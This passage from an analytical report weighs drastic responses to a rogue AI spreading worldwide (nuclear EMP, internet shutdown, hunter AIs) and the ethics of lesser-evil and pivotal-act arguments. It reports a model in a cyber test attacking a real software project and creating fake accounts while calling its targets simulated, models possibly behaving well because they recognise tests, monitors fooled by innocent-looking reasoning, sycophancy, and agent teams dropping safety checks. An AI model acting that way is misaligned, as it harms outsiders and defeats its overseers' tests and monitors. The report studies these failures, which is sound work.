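Vermeer considers a much worse case than the data-centre example. In his scenario, a rogue AI has spread or is likely to spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. He chose three options that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone at short notice.

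The most violent proposed measure is to set off nuclear warheads in space. The resulting electromagnetic pulse creates an electric field at ground level, which produces sudden voltages in wires and circuits. At the field's peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which can destroy small components, and longer wires would pick up more. A slower part of the pulse can damage the electricity grid.

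Physicists understand the electromagnetic pulse fairly well, but nobody knows what it would do to a modern data centre. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field about tenfold, and the construction of large computing facilities may shield them especially well. The pulse might therefore leave the AI's hardware intact while cutting off the electricity for everyone around it. The outage could still hurt the AI if it needs the grid more than people do. Vermeer says there is no practical way to resolve the uncertainty and that the effects are "likely unknowable" without setting off a real pulse. When the United States set off a nuclear weapon about 400 km above the Pacific in 1962, some street lights failed in Hawaii, but that result is of little use for predicting the effects on today's electronics.

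Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, because each would produce a field above three-quarters of peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, and how long that would take is unknown. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack and might respond in kind.

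Vermeer adds that an electromagnetic pulse, like any drastic measure, must do more damage to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to keep fighting it. An AI that survived in shielded machines would face opponents who had just destroyed their own power and communications. Nobody could reverse that damage. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all his conditions would be met at once.

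This is the AI measure most like stratospheric cooling, since a meaningful test would do much of the harm of actually using it. The damage would be harder to reverse, because sulphate particles fall out of the stratosphere within a couple of years, while every burned-out transformer has to be replaced with a new one.

### Shutting down the internet

A global internet shutdown would be meant to stop a rogue AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. No single switch can turn off the internet, so Vermeer examines three ways to do it.

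One proposed measure is to attack internet routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those companies are probably outside the United States, and monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it.

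Another proposal is to attack the domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, so this may be easier to arrange. But many other servers keep local copies of the records, and most lookups would probably fail only after about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without names. Vermeer says the system solves "a human problem", and the main weakness of the idea is that it might inconvenience people much more than the AI.

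The remaining option is to disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are over 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned, along with satellites and private links. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect them all quickly enough to be useful. Disabling the largest 10 to 20 exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but an AI might still be able to operate over the remaining connections.

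Accidental outages provide some evidence about how a deliberate internet shutdown might work. In a major outage in 2020, a network provider failed to honour other networks' withdrawals of their routes. Vermeer cites this failure as a way to prolong a deliberate shutdown. Such accidents show that routing failures can spread, but they happen while the rest of the internet is working and without a clever adversary looking for another route.

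An internet shutdown would have enormous side effects, because payments, public safety services, traffic control and many industrial systems depend on the internet. Vermeer also points out that a shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove it, and organise the search without the internet. If chips with a keep-alive signal were in use, the shutdown would also cut off their licences, stopping the AI and everything else running on them.

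Networks could in principle restore their routes within hours, but this may be harder in practice. When Facebook accidentally disconnected its own network in October 2021, the failure also disabled tools its engineers needed to repair it. Restoring service took about six hours, even though the rest of the internet was still working.

### AI built to hunt a rogue AI

Vermeer's third option is to use specialised AI programs, of which he describes two kinds. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. Hunter/killer AI would spread in a similar way but would find and delete the rogue AI. In theory, it could do this on hospital systems while they kept running, which makes it more attractive than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

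There is very little evidence for any of these measures. Vermeer calls the tools speculative and says that most of the technical requirements for digital vermin cannot yet be determined. The nearest real precedent is probably Welchia, a self-copying program that someone released in 2003 to remove another one, called Blaster. Welchia deleted Blaster and tried to install the patch that blocked it, but generated so much traffic that it disrupted many of the networks it was supposed to help.

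Researchers could test a hunter program on an isolated network against a model they had deliberately released there. The test would be worth doing, but its result would depend on how closely the test model resembled the real one, and a stronger model might learn to avoid the hunter or take it over. A program that spreads well enough to catch a rogue AI may also be just as hard to remove, which could leave its makers with two systems outside their control. A built-in expiry date might help if the program cannot change its own code, but digital vermin are meant to evolve and so might not meet that condition.

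Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide. His analysis is preliminary and deliberately excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres. It gives good reason to doubt the three global options he examined, but it is not evidence that every measure would fail.

### An update that OpenAI withdrew

Plausible changes to a model's behavior have gone wrong, even though they seem gentler than cutting cables and developers can test them on the model itself. One example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It was an ordinary product change made outside any emergency, so it is evidence about testing and reversal rather than about safety measures themselves.

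On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and bad ideas. OpenAI later said the new signal had weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

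OpenAI had tested the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a limited live trial seemed to like the new version, though asking whether people like a model is a poor way to find out whether it flatters them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This fast and fairly complete reversal was possible because OpenAI still had the old version and controlled the servers that ran the new one. Neither would help with copies on other people's machines. The reversal also could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

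### Telling a model that its target is real

If an AI agent is attacking a real hospital because it thinks the hospital is part of an exercise, the obvious remedy is to tell it that the hospital is real. An incident in July 2026 gave researchers a chance to test this remedy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, set Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world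 harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident from just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world so that the model's actions could do no damage. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would be harmful.

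With the added information, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. This took about four edits on average. But even with 16 edits, it went on attacking in every run.

An explicit prohibition was far more effective. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. The researchers also note that people would usually give such an instruction directly rather than in a summary, so a direct order might have worked better or worse.

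Järviniemi and colleagues suspect what they call motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish its task. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They had only indirect evidence about the cause because they could not examine how Anthropic had trained the model.

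The replays were in fact simulations, so a model that believed this was right, even if its reasons were bad. AISI's researchers think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold despite this problem, but they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models.

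The researchers also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The newer Anthropic models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the test. They were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate this effect from a real improvement.

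A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may not help much if the reasoning contains an innocent explanation. For this reason, one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an incident separate from the AISI one. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the AISI incident immediately. Both claims may be true, since creating fake accounts is easier to recognise as wrong than some other actions.

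Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the problem, including a broken hacking challenge that the model cannot solve within the rules.

### Safety checks in teams of agents

Another remedy is to have agents check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this and several alternatives on five Claude models. It built on earlier evidence that a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model.

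In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating just the 27 needed to meet the safety target would bring the average cost to $1,445.

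Each team had one manager and eight programmers, each working on a separate part. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. With Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, it was about 35 points lower. With two weaker models, it was only about one and five points lower.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, whether they worked in pairs, reviewed one another more widely or sent everything to the manager. Telling reviewers to focus on safety did not fix this. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked well with three models but unevenly with the other two. The most reliable approach combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

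The likely explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced single agents' average advantage from 24 points to about 4. A reviewer may correctly approve one part while nobody checks the whole.

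The result is useful but narrow. Each model and arrangement typically had about 30 runs, another Claude model judged how the agents had behaved, and no other company's models were tested. A higher safety score also had a drawback, because catching more sepsis usually meant treating more healthy patients too. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the ranking of remedies was similar but the gaps were smaller. Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task but the smallest in the news task, at three points, so an operator could not have predicted one from the other.

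Srinivasan and colleagues give reason to doubt that adding a second agent to check the first makes a system safer, as people might assume in an emergency. They also give reason to try a safety lead instead. However, they studied a team writing software under no attack, which is very different from a team trying to contain a runaway model.

### When a measure works but total risk rises

Besides failing or causing damage directly, a measure can work as intended and still leave the world in more danger because of what people do once they have it.

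In *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne compare AI development to a climb. If a climber is certain to fall eventually, equipment that prevents early falls only lets them fall from higher up. They argue that safety measures may likewise prevent small AI failures and so allow people to build more powerful systems, whose eventual failure will be worse.

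The argument assumes that AI systems will eventually fail whatever people do, that more powerful systems tend to do more harm when they fail, and that safety measures tend to let systems become more powerful before they fail. If all three assumptions hold, the measures do more harm than good in expectation. If failure is not inevitable, whether a measure helps depends on how likely and how harmful failure is with and without it. Suppose that an early failure is certain without a measure, and that with it any failure would come later and be 100 times as bad. The measure then reduces expected harm only if the chance of the later failure is below 1 in 100.

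The most questionable assumption is that failure is inevitable, though this is less far-fetched than it sounds. A constant 1 per cent chance of failure each year adds up to about 63 per cent over a century. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never reaches 2 per cent. The argument probably depends mainly on whether safety can improve that much faster than AI systems become dangerous, which is an open question.

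Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss three replies, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism, and find difficulties with each. Optimists deny that failure is inevitable. Defenders of mitigation say that safety measures can make failures less harmful as well as less frequent, and holists say that we should judge the measures together rather than singly. Mitigation still seems a strong reply for shutdown mechanisms, which exist to limit the damage after something has gone wrong. The argument these replies address also assumes that people will learn too little from small failures, or from the extra time that safety measures give them, to prevent the large one.

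The argument has limited force once an attack has begun. In the data-centre example, the failure has already happened, and letting it continue to avoid a bigger one later would be a strange gamble with other people's lives. The argument applies more to preparation. If a government permits stronger AI systems because it trusts its cut-off mechanism, and the mechanism then fails, the mechanism will have helped to cause the disaster.

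A similar danger can arise even if no one assumes that failure is inevitable. If a company's model has a serious, obvious fault, the company will probably not release it without attempting a fix. If the company fixes the fault completely, release is safe. A partial fix falls in a "dangerous valley" between these two cases, where the model looks good enough to release but isn't.

A partial fix to a dangerous model can raise the total risk if it makes the company more likely to release the model. In an invented example, the unrepaired model has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster if released, and the company has a 1 per cent chance of releasing it, so the total risk is 0.4 per cent. A partial fix cuts the chance of disaster after release to 10 per cent but raises the chance of release to 50 per cent. The total risk is then 5 per cent, more than 12 times as high. A fix that cut the chance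 of disaster after release to 0.2 per cent would lower the total risk even if release were certain.

The partial fix in this example really makes the model four times safer. The valley is worse when a fix mainly improves the model's test results, such as by helping it recognise tests. A company that saw its attack rate fall from 60 per cent to zero would find it hard to keep delaying a release, even if it could not tell how much of the fall was genuine.

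The valley disappears if the company would have released the model anyway, because the same partial fix then cuts the risk from 40 per cent to 10 per cent. So people who expect competition to force a release have good reason to want even partial fixes, while those who think a visible fault might still stop a release have reason to be wary of them. Governments and companies do sometimes hold models back, as with the June export order and OpenAI's halted roll-out in September. In an emergency, it may be possible to use an available partial fix on systems already running without treating it as grounds to release the next one.

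## The argument for taking the best available option

People who defend using a dangerous, untested measure rarely deny that it is dangerous. They argue that everything else is worse. Svoboda sets out this lesser evil argument in four steps for solar radiation management. Rewritten for an AI emergency, the steps are:

1. All the available options are likely to be bad.
2. If we must choose among bad options, we ought to choose the best of them.
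3. The unverified measure is likely to be the best option.
4. So we probably ought to use the unverified measure.

Step 2 is a conditional claim, so someone can accept it and still reject every measure proposed for an AI emergency. Step 3 is a claim about one particular measure, and it needs evidence. Svoboda defends only Step 2. He finds it hard to deny, as most people would, that if every option will do serious harm, one will do much less than the others, and nothing else of moral importance separates them, we ought to take that one.

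People can easily mistake agreement on step 2 for agreement on step 4. A minister who asks whether you would rather lose a few hospital systems or the whole power grid has defended only the conditional. Whether the cut-off order would save the grid depends on facts about data centres and software.

The word "likely" in step 3 is also a problem, because an option can be likely to turn out best and still be a bad choice. Suppose that, compared with a site-by-site search for the copies, the cut-off order has a 60 per cent chance of saving 1,000 more lives and a 40 per cent chance of losing 10,000 more. The order will probably turn out better, but on average it loses 3,400 more lives, so the search is the better option on the evidence. Unverified measures are especially prone to this problem because nobody has done the tests that might rule out the terrible outcome. Step 3 should therefore say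 that the measure is best on the evidence, which is harder to show.

### Whether there is another option

Step 1 is easiest to accept when people see only two options. Gardiner makes this complaint about what he calls the "Arm the Future" argument for early research into geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the environment on a global scale. The argument's defenders grant that cutting emissions is by far the best climate policy, but they say that countries have made little progress on it and that there is little reason to expect better. Some decades from now, people may therefore have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, which would be bad, but less bad than the catastrophe. The defenders conclude that scientists should start serious research now, because otherwise future people will not be able to choose geoengineering.

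The argument appeals even to people who dislike the technology, because it starts from the premise that the technology is bad. That makes it better than the simpler argument that geoengineering is cheap. Gardiner remarks that nobody decides whether to have brain surgery based on the price of the knife.

Applied to AI, the argument is that the best policy is to avoid building dangerous systems, but governments are doing too little to stop people building them. Governments may one day face a runaway model they have no way to shut down, so they should build a cut-off mechanism now.

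Gardiner replies that people with decades to prepare have many more options than these. Even if governments never regulate emissions properly, they could fund a crash programme to make clean energy very cheap, keep a reserve of solar panels for emergency use, or set up an international scheme to help refugees. None of these is an evil. In the AI case, hospitals could keep local copies of their records and practise working without the network. Both an attack and the cut-off order would be less deadly if hospitals could manage for three days without their data centres.

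Gardiner asks whether a claimed emergency is the most relevant one, and that question applies here too. Criminals using an ordinary AI model to attack hospitals may be a more likely emergency than a runaway model, and shutting down hundreds of data centres would be a poor response to such attacks. So even if a measure is the lesser evil in one scenario, spending the budget on it can still be foolish.

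Defenders of Arm the Future tend to say that better options are politically impossible. Gardiner reasonably asks why, if politics is so hopeless, a modest research programme should have better prospects. But geoengineering needs less collective action than the alternatives, as the philosopher Christopher Freiman notes in *Picking Our Poison* (2022), which defends it as a last resort. A cut-off mechanism has the same advantage, because one government can build it, whereas slowing AI development may need the agreement of several. As Freiman acknowledges, a country that can act alone can also put others at risk.

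The objection that this argument leaves out options also appears in the AI debate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at everything, to kill everyone if companies build it soon. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they consider the argument that humanity must gamble on building it now because it could cure people who will otherwise die. They answer that "now or never" is a false dichotomy, because people could instead pursue ordinary medical research, use narrow AI systems to speed it up, and take the time to build smarter systems properly.

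Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing whether to build superintelligence for its benefits, so their point does not directly apply to safety measures. A late cure still helps everyone alive when it arrives, but a cut-off order may be useless once the copies have spread. Even so, it is worth looking for the option that a stark choice leaves out. In the data-centre example, the authorities could send the order only to sites that no hospital depends on.

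The biggest option that people leave out is to stop developing more capable AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, propose a way to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

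The coalition would also restrict some research, because better methods would weaken a limit on computing alone. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three every year.

They admit that a halt, which might last decades, would sacrifice some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry, give up the American lead and create openings for authoritarian abuse. They also say that governments are not yet willing to agree to it. A halt isn't an available option for a single company, or for the United States alone, since they estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. But the American and Chinese governments could do it together, and the main obstacle is that they don't want to.

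A government that refuses a better option cannot honestly say it has no choice. Its advisers are in a harder position, because they may have to plan around what it will actually do. Philosophers disagree about a similar problem. Suppose a treatment is the best available if a patient takes a pill every day but dangerous if he stops, and he knows he will stop. Some say he should start the treatment and keep taking the pills, since he can, while others say he should refuse it. The second view seems better for safety planning, where a plan that depends on unlikely good behaviour would put other people at risk.

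None of this helps authorities whose networks are already under attack. They have no time to negotiate a treaty, so step 1 may be true for them even though it was false for their predecessors two years earlier. The halt is also an unverified measure. Nobody has tried one, and a secret project might defeat it. Scher and colleagues defend it by arguing that racing towards superintelligence is riskier, which is a lesser evil argument with a different measure in step 3.

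### What makes an option the best one

The best option is plausibly the one that does the least harm, but that principle has to be stated carefully. Svoboda (2012), in *Is Aerosol Geoengineering Ethically Preferable to Other Climate Change Strategies?*, tests several principles. Banning anything that *could* harm someone would rule out driving and surgery, and even banning only what *would* harm someone would rule out chemotherapy and, in some situations, every option, including doing nothing.

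A rule to choose whichever option does the least harm ignores benefits. It would favour a policy that does slight harm and no good over one that does somewhat more harm and an enormous amount of good. Svoboda therefore proposes the narrower principle that if every available option would do more harm than good, we ought to choose the one that would do the least net harm.

Svoboda thinks even this principle holds only provisionally, because there may be a good moral reason to make an exception. His main example is fairness. Suppose that cutting off one poor region's data centres would cause 40 deaths, while spreading the disruption across the country would cause 45. Cutting off the region minimises harm, but someone who cares about fairness may accept five more deaths to avoid making one group bear all the harm, especially if that group has borne it before. Svoboda takes no position on whether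 fairness should take priority in such cases, but suggests that compensation could reduce the unfairness. Compensation works for lost income and spoiled medicine, but much less well for deaths.

He treats uncertainty about which option does the least harm as a separate problem, one that makes the principle hard to apply but not wrong. This is reasonable for a well-tested measure, but uncertainty is most of the problem with an unverified one, and decision-makers need some rule for handling it.

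Suppose waiting will certainly lead to 500 deaths, while sending the order has a 95 per cent chance of leading to 100 deaths and a 5 per cent chance of 5,000. Sending the order leads to 345 deaths on average, so a rule to minimise expected deaths favours sending it, while a rule to avoid the worst outcome favours waiting. Expected deaths seem the better guide here, because a rule that looks only at the worst outcome would forbid almost any rescue that might go wrong. The case for caution is stronger when nobody could recover from the bad outcome, or when the 5 per cent is little more than a guess.

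### Harming some people to save others

Counting deaths also leaves out whether the authorities helped cause them. Most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Svoboda mentions this distinction in his 2012 paper but sets it aside, though it matters a great deal to the hospital patients. If the authorities do nothing, the attack may kill people, but if they send the order and a hospital's systems fail, they will have helped to kill any patients who die as a result.

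The authorities do not provide the service, which weakens the defense that the order only withdraws it. A doctor who stops giving her own help may be letting a patient die, but a stranger who unplugs the patient's ventilator kills him. The authorities are more like the stranger, though they have better reasons.

It counts in their favour that the patients' deaths would be a side effect. In the standard example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think that you may divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person, but that you may not push a man into its path to stop it. Pushing him uses his body as the means of rescue. The cut-off order does not use the patients in this way, because it would work just as well if all of them survived. But diverting the trolley redirects an existing danger, whereas the order creates a new one, the outage, which some philosophers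 think is harder to justify.

A lesser-evil justification, in moral philosophy, is one for harming innocent people to prevent a much greater harm to others. It differs from self-defence, where the attacker has given up some protection by attacking. The patients have attacked no one and keep their full right not to be harmed, which is why, on the usual view, the harm prevented must be so much greater than the harm done.

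**Threshold deontology** is a more general theory of this kind. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have better results. Absolutists think this is true however much is at stake, while threshold deontologists think the rule gives way once the stakes are high enough. Even Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, left open whether people may violate them to avoid a catastrophe.

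Suppose the order would kill 30 patients, and a real attack would kill 3,000 people if nobody stopped it. If the authorities are sure that the attack is real and that the order will work, they save 100 people for each patient they kill. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that the attack is real, and a 20 per cent chance that the order would stop a real one, the expected number saved falls to 300, or ten for each patient. Someone who minimises expected deaths would still send the order. A threshold deontologist who requires a ratio of fifty to one would send it in the first case but not the second. So the lack of testing can make the order wrong even when it has the better expected result.

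Critics say that any threshold is arbitrary. If saving 50 people for each one killed is enough, why not 49? This objection is weaker than it looks, since many useful distinctions have vague boundaries, including the one between a child and an adult. The vagueness is more dangerous in practice, because officials under pressure can set the threshold so that their preferred option passes. They could guard against this by agreeing on a rough ratio before the emergency.

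The philosopher Helen Frowe argued in 2018 that when others need saving, people are ordinarily required, not merely permitted, to act on a lesser-evil justification. She sees these as cases of rescue, which is normally a duty unless it requires too great a sacrifice from the rescuer or violates somebody's rights. If she is right and the order is justified, the authorities may not refuse to send it just to avoid feeling guilty about the patients' deaths. Her argument supports the word "ought" in step 2. It also makes a mistake in step 3 more dangerous, because officials who wrongly believe the order is justified will think they have a duty to send it.

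The order affects patients differently. If the attack would disable the power grid, many of them would die without the order too. For them, the order replaces one deadly risk with another, which they might well accept. The hardest case is a patient whose hospital has its own generators but keeps its drug records in a distant data centre. That patient would probably survive the attack and might die because of the order. If the authorities can identify such hospitals in time and exempt their servers, an order covering every site is no longer the best available option.

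### Opacity, denial and the unthinkable

One of Gardiner's several objections to lesser evil arguments in general is that they are often opaque. People who make them typically describe two bad options in a few words and call one the lesser evil without giving reasons. For example, "Shut down the data centres or let the attack continue" leaves out which data centres would close, for how long, and whether hospitals would get any warning. A 20-minute shutdown with a warning might be a lesser evil than the attack even if a three-day shutdown without one is not.

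Opacity is mainly a fault in how people present the argument, and they can correct it by describing the options properly. But they can describe an unverified measure only as far as they understand it, and if they are enthusiastic, they may assume the best about the rest. Freiman finds it plausible that geoengineering research will emphasise benefits and understate drawbacks, but replies that people invested in any policy tend to do the same. That is true, and it is a reason to have someone other than a measure's designers write the description.

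Another obstacle is denial. Some people refuse to choose the lesser evil because it is still an evil. Immanuel Kant held that you should not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Most people think this is absurd, but Gardiner offers a case in which refusal is more attractive: you could prevent some great evil by killing your innocent grandmother in cold blood, and it is not obvious that you should.

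The grandmother case is a good objection to the view that step 2 is true by definition. It is a weaker objection to the cut-off order, which does not require anyone to set out to kill a particular innocent person. Someone who refused every action that would foreseeably kill somebody would also have to oppose evacuating a hospital before a flood, since moving frail patients can kill some of them.

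Gardiner's third objection comes from Bernard Williams, who thought some acts are unthinkable, meaning that a decent person would not even treat them as options. Gardiner illustrates it with what he calls the Survival Argument. Climate change may plunge the world into chaos, and my family may then have to fight or starve. Fighting is less bad, and we will fight badly unless we prepare, so we should take the children out of school now and train them for combat. This argument has much the same steps as Arm the Future, yet devoting ourselves to this plan while we could still help prevent the chaos seems to evade our responsibility.

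In *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable* (2011), Christopher Preston describes a presumption against geoengineering in environmental ethics that is strong enough to make it almost unthinkable. He considers a lesser evil argument as one reason to suspend that presumption.

Freiman argues, against Gardiner, that if people really must choose between a catastrophe and less harmful geoengineering, they ought to choose geoengineering. He finds the appeal to the unthinkable unpersuasive because people need to compare the risks of acting and not acting, which they cannot do if they refuse to consider an option. He also argues that possible unforeseen long-term harm is not enough to rule out geoengineering as a last resort, since a climate catastrophe may have unforeseen effects too.

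Both replies are sound but limited. The second shows that uncertainty on one side does not settle the matter, but not that the uncertainties are equal. People may understand a week-old attack much better than a self-copying program written to stop it. As for the first, a person can consider an option without adopting it, and RAND would be negligent if it refused to think about electromagnetic pulses. But a company that hires people and builds tools for a drastic step has gone well beyond considering it, and the preparation can do harm even if the company never takes the step.

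### Pivotal acts

In 2022, AI safety researchers disagreed about that kind of preparation. A pivotal act, a term associated with Yudkowsky, is a single drastic step that changes the world's course enough to avert disaster, typically by stopping others from building dangerous AI. His best-known example, which he did not present as his actual plan, was using a powerful AI system to destroy the world's graphics processors, the chips that most AI depends on.

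*“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, sets out an argument he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to this argument, AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, which means making it act on human values. If the first group to build AGI does so safely but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware.

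Critch accepted the first premise and a slightly modified second, but rejected the conclusion. Like Gardiner, he objected that the argument leaves out options, because the group need not do everything itself. Long before it has AGI, the group will probably develop other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

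He also argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm and worsens the dangerous race the act is supposed to end. A company planning to sabotage its rivals needs employees who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Those employees will find it hard to work with other institutions and may come to distrust one another. If they get a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Rivals who learn of the plan, perhaps from former employees, will fear for their property and safety and will take more risks to get ahead.

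Critch thought that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware quickly, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for use against a runaway system or an irresponsible state, but he objected to AI companies planning such attacks. He added that an AGI carrying out the attack might itself be deceptive. A pivotal act would thus be an extreme case of an unverified measure, because a company would be trusting a new system with a task that nobody could rehearse.

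In a comment on the post, one critic replied that people favour pivotal acts because they think most organisations will never take the danger seriously. Telling them that regulation is everyone's job does not help if nobody else will do it, the critic argued, because "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." I expect many defenders would agree that outside help would be better if they could get it, so the disagreement is mostly about step 3, particularly whether governments can be persuaded in time.

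Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many smaller acts. This would take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

These positions date from 2022, and some of the evidence has since changed. The US order of 12 June 2026 showed that a government would act abruptly against a leading company's models. This counts against the claim that governments will never act, but it is weaker evidence that they will act wisely, or that several will act together, as a worldwide ban would require.

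Scher and colleagues at the institute have proposed a treaty among states. It would still allow coercion, beginning with diplomacy and economic sanctions and escalating to other means of disrupting the work if a country kept trying to build superintelligence. But governments would use coercion under an agreement with published terms, which meets much of Critch's objection. The proposal does not fully answer the commenter, because governments have not yet agreed to it.

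### When a careful developer should deploy

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, discussed a less violent version of the problem. He imagined a company called Magma that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system.

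If Magma deploys its own system too early, the system may have dangerous goals and cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky called this *action risk*. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy a worse system, which he called *inaction risk*. He compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine can endanger all the racers.

He was more cautious than some summaries of his view, which present it as a case for deploying imperfectly aligned AI before somebody careless deploys something worse. He wanted Magma to spend its lead on testing and security, and to seek agreements or even mergers with rivals so that nobody had to rush. He thought it should deploy a system only when a catastrophe was unlikely, but should then do so urgently, using the system to repair security flaws, detect dangerous AI and help align later models. An international body would monitor other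 projects and, in the worst case, press governments to shut them down.

But an "unlikely" outcome can still happen, and no developer could be certain that its system was safe. According to the lesser evil argument, the risk Magma should accept depends on the risk of waiting. If waiting would almost certainly end in disaster, even a badly flawed system could be the best available option.

Deployment can, however, raise the total risk even when action risk is lower than inaction risk. Suppose Magma's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while waiting leaves a 15 per cent chance that another developer's will. The other developers would still pose a risk after Magma deployed. If Magma's system halves that risk to 7.5 per cent, and the two risks are independent, the total risk after deployment is 1 − (0.90 × 0.925), or about 17 per cent, which is worse than waiting. Deployment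 lowers the total only if it cuts the risk from others to below about 5.6 per cent, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. Magma therefore needs evidence that its system is fairly safe and that it would protect people from other systems.

Every developer can also believe that it is the careful one. Karnofsky described two companies that would both prefer to go slowly, but each rushes because it fears the other will be less careful. If both follow the lesser evil argument, both deploy, and the world faces both risks. The developer that spends the most on safety may not have the safest model, so a company that reasoned honestly would sometimes have to let a rival go first. Few companies seem likely to do this without an agreement that gave them something in return.

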